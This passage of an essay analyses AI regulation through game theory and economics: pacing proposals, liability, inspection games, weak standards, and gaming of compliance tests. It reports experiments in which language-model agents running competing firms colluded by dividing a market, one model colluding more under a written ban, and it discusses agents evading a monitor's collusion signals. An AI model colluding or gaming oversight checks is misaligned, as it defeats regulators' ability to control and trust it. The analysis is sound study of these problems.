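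This is a good reason to raise the threshold but a weaker one to reject the whole plan, because a rule that started at 10²⁷ would apply mainly to the companies asking for it. Other parts of Amodei's proposal don't look like an attempt to shield Anthropic. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says a company that complies with the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

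But a slowdown could also protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race to the bottom is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If everyone has to slow down by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Under the pacing rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, only the leader slows at first, so the follower can catch up. It would therefore be informative to see whether the leading companies support limits that apply only to whoever is ahead.

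According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model can help improve the next, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This conduct fits a company in a social dilemma, which would do less alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone, but it also fits a company that mainly wants to slow its rivals.

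A supporter's motive for backing a rule may matter less than it seems. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that American bans on Sunday liquor sales had support from Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and from bootleggers, who could sell more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits are a reason to examine such a law closely, but they don't show whether it does more good than harm. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) applies similar reasoning, arguing that the government should regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the solution.

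Capture can also lead to too little regulation. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks, who has extensive investments in AI, of steering policy to the industry's benefit. The accusation comes from a campaigning group and doesn't prove that Sacks is wrong about the threshold, just as Anthropic's interests don't prove that Amodei is wrong about the danger. But it means opponents of oversight can't assume that leaving the rules alone is neutral.

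### What an overseer doesn't know

Even an honest overseer may not know enough to help. The right policy in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the hazard, which nobody has measured. In Pinter's model, the same charge on computing capacity can raise welfare in one sector and lower it in another. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. An overseer that gets these rules wrong could hold back harmless models for years or approve a dangerous one.

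Ignorance is most of all a reason to avoid detailed, permanent rules. It is also a reason to find out more first, which is the purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators could also give companies the assurance that pacing requires, even if the government never ordered anyone to slow down.

The employees' letter is easier to defend than the November plan for a similar reason. Building the tools for a slowdown is much less disruptive than slowing down, and nobody has to use them if the danger turns out to be small. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that if nobody prepares in advance, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. The tools still carry some risk, since a government that can verify and stop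 AI development could use that power for other ends.

### Countries outside the overseer's reach

A national overseer can slow only the companies it governs. If companies elsewhere keep going, the race continues between countries, and no government has authority over all of them. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei fears, oversight must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It proposes giving an international body the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

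A country with a lead can still slow down alone for a while. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can together give up nine months before anyone overtakes them. Whether that helps depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that safety will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, American development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

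Lifland's plan uses up some of the American lead whether or not China agrees. That is worthwhile if American restraint makes an agreement much more likely, but not if China would race regardless, as in Tan's model. A national law without an agreement is easier to justify if Amodei is right about how much time safety needs, because the existing lead could then cover much of it.

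## Which forms of oversight change the incentives, and how do they fail?

To stop a harmful action, an overseer has to make it less profitable or harder to hide. The usual tools are charges, liability, inspections with fines, and minimum standards. Each works in theory under particular conditions, and most disappointing results occur where one of those conditions is missing.

### A charge equal to the harm

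In the ten-agent game, where an act earns the actor 3 and takes 1 from each of the ten agents, a charge of 9 per act makes the actor bear the full harm. If *k* others act, an agent that also acts gets 2 − *k* − 9 = −7 − *k*, while one that refrains gets −*k*. So nobody acts or pays the charge, and each agent gets 0 instead of the −7 it would get if all ten acted without the charge.

Any charge above 2 would stop these agents, but the exact size matters when agents differ. If one agent has an urgent job and would gain 12 from acting, its act does the group more good than harm. With a charge of 9 it still acts, because 12 − 1 − 9 = 2, whereas a ban or a charge of 15 would stop it. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know what each agent gains, only how much harm an act does. That harm is hard to estimate when it is a small chance of a disaster. The overseer can also easily leave out some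 of the people harmed. If 90 outsiders lose 1 each as well, the right charge is 99.

A recent simulation seems to show that charges of this kind lower welfare without making deals less likely to be harmful. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026), simple programs, some honest and some deceptive, made deals with one another. Each deal had some probability of being harmful. As the share of a deal's expected harm charged to its two parties rose from 0 to 100%, total welfare fell from 262 to −68, while the average probability that a deal was harmful stayed at 31.5%.

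The programs followed fixed scripts, so the harm stayed the same. A charge works by giving agents a reason to behave differently, and these programs couldn't change their behavior.

The fall in welfare comes mostly from how the simulation counts harm and charges. The published formulas and figures imply that an average deal is worth about 1 to the two parties together and does about 0.63 of harm. At the 100% setting, each party pays the full 0.63, so the simulation charges for the same harm twice and leaves the pair with about −0.26 instead of 0.37. The welfare totals also treat the charges as lost money rather than as revenue for someone, and they omit the harm when there is no charge. With both of these corrected, the deals are worth about the same to everyone combined at every level of the charge.

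In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt let agents adjust how choosy they were about deals. With the full charge in place, this cut measured harm by 34% and restored much of the lost welfare. Helou (2026) gives this result some theoretical support in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, proving that an overseer can first use payments to find out how a learning agent responds, then use them to steer it. Total welfare approaches the best possible level in the long run, provided the agent learns reasonably well from its own rewards.

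A charge that doesn't target the harm itself would probably fail even with clever agents. A tax on every deal, for example, gives nobody a reason to prefer the safe ones. When such a tax was raised from 0 to 30% in the simulation, welfare fell from 136 to 72 and deals became slightly more harmful.

### Liability, and losses no company can pay

Under liability, a court orders a company to compensate its victims after the damage has occurred. Nobody has to estimate the risk in advance, because the court can look at what happened.

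Suppose that skipping a test saves a company $4 million and adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $10 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would run the test. But a company with $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 million and it skips the test. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. In this example, liability gives only companies with more than $400 million to lose a reason to run the test. A larger accident wouldn't change that threshold, because companies below it would already lose everything and the victims would bear the extra harm.

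Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can see whether the company runs the test. If the law makes the company buy $1 billion of cover, the premium will be about $10 million higher without the test, so the company spends $4 million on the test to save $10 million. If the insurer can't see, the premium is the same either way and the company loses nothing in an accident, so insurance makes it more careless than before, an effect called *moral hazard*.

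In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that their cover creates. Insurers can make customers bear part of each loss, monitor their precautions, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but others have underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged customers to hide information.

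Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes that insurance is most useful for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since a company that harms its customers already loses sales. For frontier AI, Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout would prefer the insurer to be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers, and would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to monitor the others.

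But an insurer can also run out of money. Under an insurance mandate, payouts are limited by the insurer's assets instead of the developer's, which may be enough for a $1 billion accident but not for a $1 trillion one. In the race models where a catastrophe destroys every lab, there may be nobody left to pay and no court to order payment. For losses that large, someone has to collect the money before the disaster. Liability then becomes a charge on risk again, and the risk is hard to estimate.

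### How often must an inspector look?

Because a fine can be larger than the harm, it can deter a company even when inspections are rare. If a shortcut earns 10 and the fine is 40, a company facing inspection with probability *p* expects to gain 10 − 40*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1/4. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) states that to deter agents from colluding, the probability of detection times the penalty must likewise at least equal the gain.

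A higher fine may not reduce violations, because the inspector also responds to incentives. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 3, and catching a violation is worth 15. If the company always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting to save the 3. The company would then start cheating, and the inspector would start inspecting again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only Nash equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

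A company will randomise between cheating and complying only if both are worth the same to it. This requires 10 = 40*p*, where *p* is the probability of inspection, so the inspector must inspect 1/4 of the time. The inspector must also be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If the company cheats with probability *q*, an inspection is worth 15*q* and costs 3, so *q* must be 1/5.

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
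|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 20% |
| Fine rises from 40 to 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Inspection cost falls from 3 to 1.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Inspector keeps half of the 40 fine | 25% | 9% |

The higher fine reduces the number of inspections but doesn't change the violation rate. If violations became any rarer, inspecting would no longer be worthwhile for the inspector. The violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs, so it falls when inspections become cheaper or the reward for finding a violation rises. The Swiss village of Törbel let the official keep half of each fine, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

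These results assume that the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. An overseer who can commit in advance to inspecting at random, slightly more than a quarter of the time, stops the cheating completely. A legal duty to inspect, or a budget that can only be spent on inspections, may therefore reduce cheating more than a higher fine would. With such a commitment, a higher fine reduces the number of inspections needed, and at a fine of 100 slightly more than a tenth of the time is enough. The company also has to be able to pay the fine. A company with only 30 can't lose more than that, even if the fine is 100, so the overseer has to inspect at least a third of the time.

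### Regulators who need a reason to regulate

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, study a larger game that includes the public. A user chooses whether to adopt an AI system, a developer whether to make it safe, and a regulator whether to enforce the rules. The developer earns 4 if the user adopts the system, pays 0.5 to make it safe, and loses 1.5 if it is unsafe and the regulator enforces the rules. The regulator also earns 4 if the user adopts, for example because taxes on AI sales fund its budget, and enforcement costs it either 0.5 or 5.

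If users adopt regardless, the regulator gets its payoff of 4 even if it does nothing. Punishing a developer costs it a further 0.5. Even if every developer is cutting corners, enforcement is worthwhile only if the regulator's reward for each offender it catches is more than 1 when enforcement is cheap, or more than 5.5 when it is expensive. Earlier work on this game used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whatever has earned others more. In most cases it predicted that users would trust, developers would cut corners and regulators would do nothing.

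Users can change this by adopting only when the regulator is known to enforce. A lenient regulator then gets nothing. If enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gets 3.5 by enforcing, and the developer gets 3.5 by complying rather than 2.5 by not complying. Users get a safe product, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing even when the developer complies, so it stops enforcing and users don't adopt. Public trust can therefore discipline a regulator, but only if people can see what the regulator does and the cost of enforcement is low enough.

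Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play all three roles. In one-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, even where enforcement was expensive. It made Mistral Large's players less trusting and less compliant, and they settled on no trust, no safety and no enforcement even where enforcement was cheap. Some choices made little sense given the payoffs. In one version, an unsafe system was still slightly useful, so a user always gained by adopting it, yet GPT-4o's users tended to refuse when enforcement was expensive.

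Buscemi and colleagues suspect that training data about real regulators influenced the models' choices. The two models, both now old, disagreed, which is a good reason not to use a language model to predict how the public or the industry will respond to a new rule.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an economic model in which a minimum safety standard can make products less safe. A provider builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Either company can add safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds. Revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and the two companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests.

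Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Each gets only half of the revenue from any safety it adds, so each stops at 0.25, beyond which more safety would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lets the provider do nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist's profit falls to about 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market, and the provider's rises to 0.245. The rule therefore makes the product less safe, lowering its level to 0.49.

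A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but the loss can be larger. If the companies split the revenue equally, the same formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by a quarter at the bottom of that range. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split, unless one company takes everything, some weak floor lowers safety. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety in this way.

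The remedy in the model is to regulate both companies. If the provider has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between the companies wouldn't have achieved this, because once the provider had invested its 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75. So a company that asks for regulation may want to bind its business partner rather than burden its competitors, which is what David Sacks suspects Anthropic of trying to do.

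Weak standards can reduce safety in Laufer and colleagues' model, but in Tsoy's model a standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers total safety. The timing of the fee negotiation may explain the difference. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it can expect a lower fee if it leaves that work to others, whereas the provider in Laufer and colleagues' model has a guaranteed share. Weak standards also reduce safety in that model only if customers pay for safety. If the danger falls only on outsiders, neither company earns anything from preventing it, so unregulated safety is zero and a standard cannot lower it. The risk of backfiring is therefore mainly limited to rules about ordinary product quality, which companies already put some effort into.

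### Passing the test without improving the product

Some tests of whether a product meets a standard can't separate good products from bad ones, however much data the regulator collects. Suppose a rule requires a system to be at least 80% accurate for each of two groups of people. A provider has one model that is 95% accurate for the first group and 70% for the second, and another with the figures reversed. Both models fail, but if the provider answers each query with one of the two at random, the service is 82.5% accurate for both groups and passes, though neither model has improved.

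Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator who sees only a system's test results and sets licence terms that depend on them. Each provider then decides whether entering the market is worth the fee. The paper proves that the regulator can keep out every provider that breaks the rule and admit every one that meets it only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary.) Checklists often violate this condition. Each item can be enforceable by itself while the full list is not, because a mixture of systems that fail different items can pass. The regulator can block these mixtures by being stricter, but then some honest providers fail as well.

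It is debatable whether the mixture in the example is a trick, since both groups do get 82.5% accuracy on average, which may be all the rule was meant to ensure. The theorem is more worrying for requirements that must hold in every case, such as that a system never help anyone make a weapon.

### Releasing a model to change the rules

Regulators who keep their rules up to date have a different weakness. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of about 80,000 simulated games between 13 language models to analyze a market in which Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the market's rules, such as the maximum number of bargaining rounds, to make the equilibrium as fair as possible.

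In one example with four models available, the best rules score 1.00 for fairness, and Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that score 0.990. Nobody uses the fifth model under the new rules, but releasing it has raised what Alice gets to 0.52 and lowered what Bob gets to 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect.

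In an analysis of more than 50,000 hypothetical releases of this kind, many helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the released model went unused and the effect came from the change of rules. Letting the regulator ban one model of its choice made things worse, because it added a decision that a release could influence. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, the share rose from 25% to 41%.

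This regulator recalculates everything after each release and never looks ahead. A legislature that takes years to amend a law would be much harder to steer, but it would often have the wrong rules, since the old rules were no longer the best ones after 43 to 53% of releases. Shapira and colleagues don't claim that anyone has yet steered a regulator this way in a real market, and none of the developers in their data released a model for this purpose.

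### Rules for the agents themselves

An overseer can also regulate agents directly, on the platform where they trade. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model agents ran competing firms that both made the same two products. Agents in this market tend to collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

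The researchers compared three regimes. The first had no rules. The second added a ban on collusion to each agent's prompt. In the third, a program checked the public figures on output and market shares for signs of collusion and applied published penalties. It began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market. Each round, the agents read a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover it. The researchers ran each regime 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs.

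| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban only | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Published penalties, enforced | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The flat prohibition that worked best in the die-roll experiments named the exact act, and that task involved nobody to coordinate with. An agent can gradually come to divide a market without taking any step that looks like breaking a rule.

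The penalties had a much larger effect, but they didn't deter the agents from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total. We can't tell from the experiment whether the fines caused the improvement, because the same regime gave agents frequent and specific feedback. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the feedback.

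Another problem is that the program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers used the same two signs to judge how severe the collusion was. Agents that learned to avoid those signs while still keeping output low would appear to have stopped colluding. Prices would have been a better test. Some specialisation is also good for customers. In the earlier experiment that this one follows, the firms divided the market most clearly when each could make one product more cheaply than its rival.

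Suspending an AI agent, unlike penalizing a person, has no deterrent effect if the owner can replace the agent in a minute. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a developer can change a banned "Model A" by 1% and bring it back as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Fining the owner works if the platform knows who the owner is and can stop them from opening a new account.

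Idowu and colleagues also suggest borrowing leniency from cartel law, where the first member to confess escapes punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. An agent that reported its partners could get the same treatment. Violations would then take less effort to detect, which makes them less frequent in the inspection game. Leniency would do less against agents that only react to each other's prices, since they may have nothing to confess.

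### What present law does to the incentives

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, relies on audits. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, so in the inspection game the fine is zero and no number of inspections makes a shortcut unprofitable. The audits can still matter if customers, investors or Congress react to the findings, but the accord doesn't require the companies to publish them.

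Gan finds that the accord doesn't slow the race between three labs, because each gains as much from speed as it did before. Audits might still lead labs to spend more on safety. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't react, but they respond by putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research and leaving nothing for customers. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%. The text of the accord suggests that it might make sense to turn its four steps into law. That could add penalties, but there would still be no limit on speed. (Gan's model doesn't cover how good the audits are at catching problems.)

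American states have gone further than the accord by making some duties compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

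A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Even if every violation were detected, a $1 million fine would deter only those worth less than that to the developer. The fine may be enough to enforce these duties, since publishing a document or filing a report costs little. It is less likely to be enough when a report would spoil an important launch.

These laws mostly produce information, which has some value. Whistleblowers make violations easier to find. In the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress can sustain a slower pace. But safety frameworks and incident reports reveal little about how fast a rival is developing unreleased models.

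Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Requiring audits every year keeps inspections from lapsing when everyone seems to be complying. But a developer knows roughly when the auditors will come, and it may train and release several models between audits.

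The European Union has the largest penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million. If the Commission catches a quarter of violations, a fine of that size deters those worth less than $75 million.

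The fine depends on the size of the company, however, not the size of the harm. A shortcut that raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 percentage point does $1 billion of expected harm, more than three times the maximum fine. Losing access to the European market could cost a developer much more than the fine, and the Commission can threaten this before anything goes wrong. But a developer can also leave Europe, and Europeans would still suffer their share of the harm from a disaster that started elsewhere.
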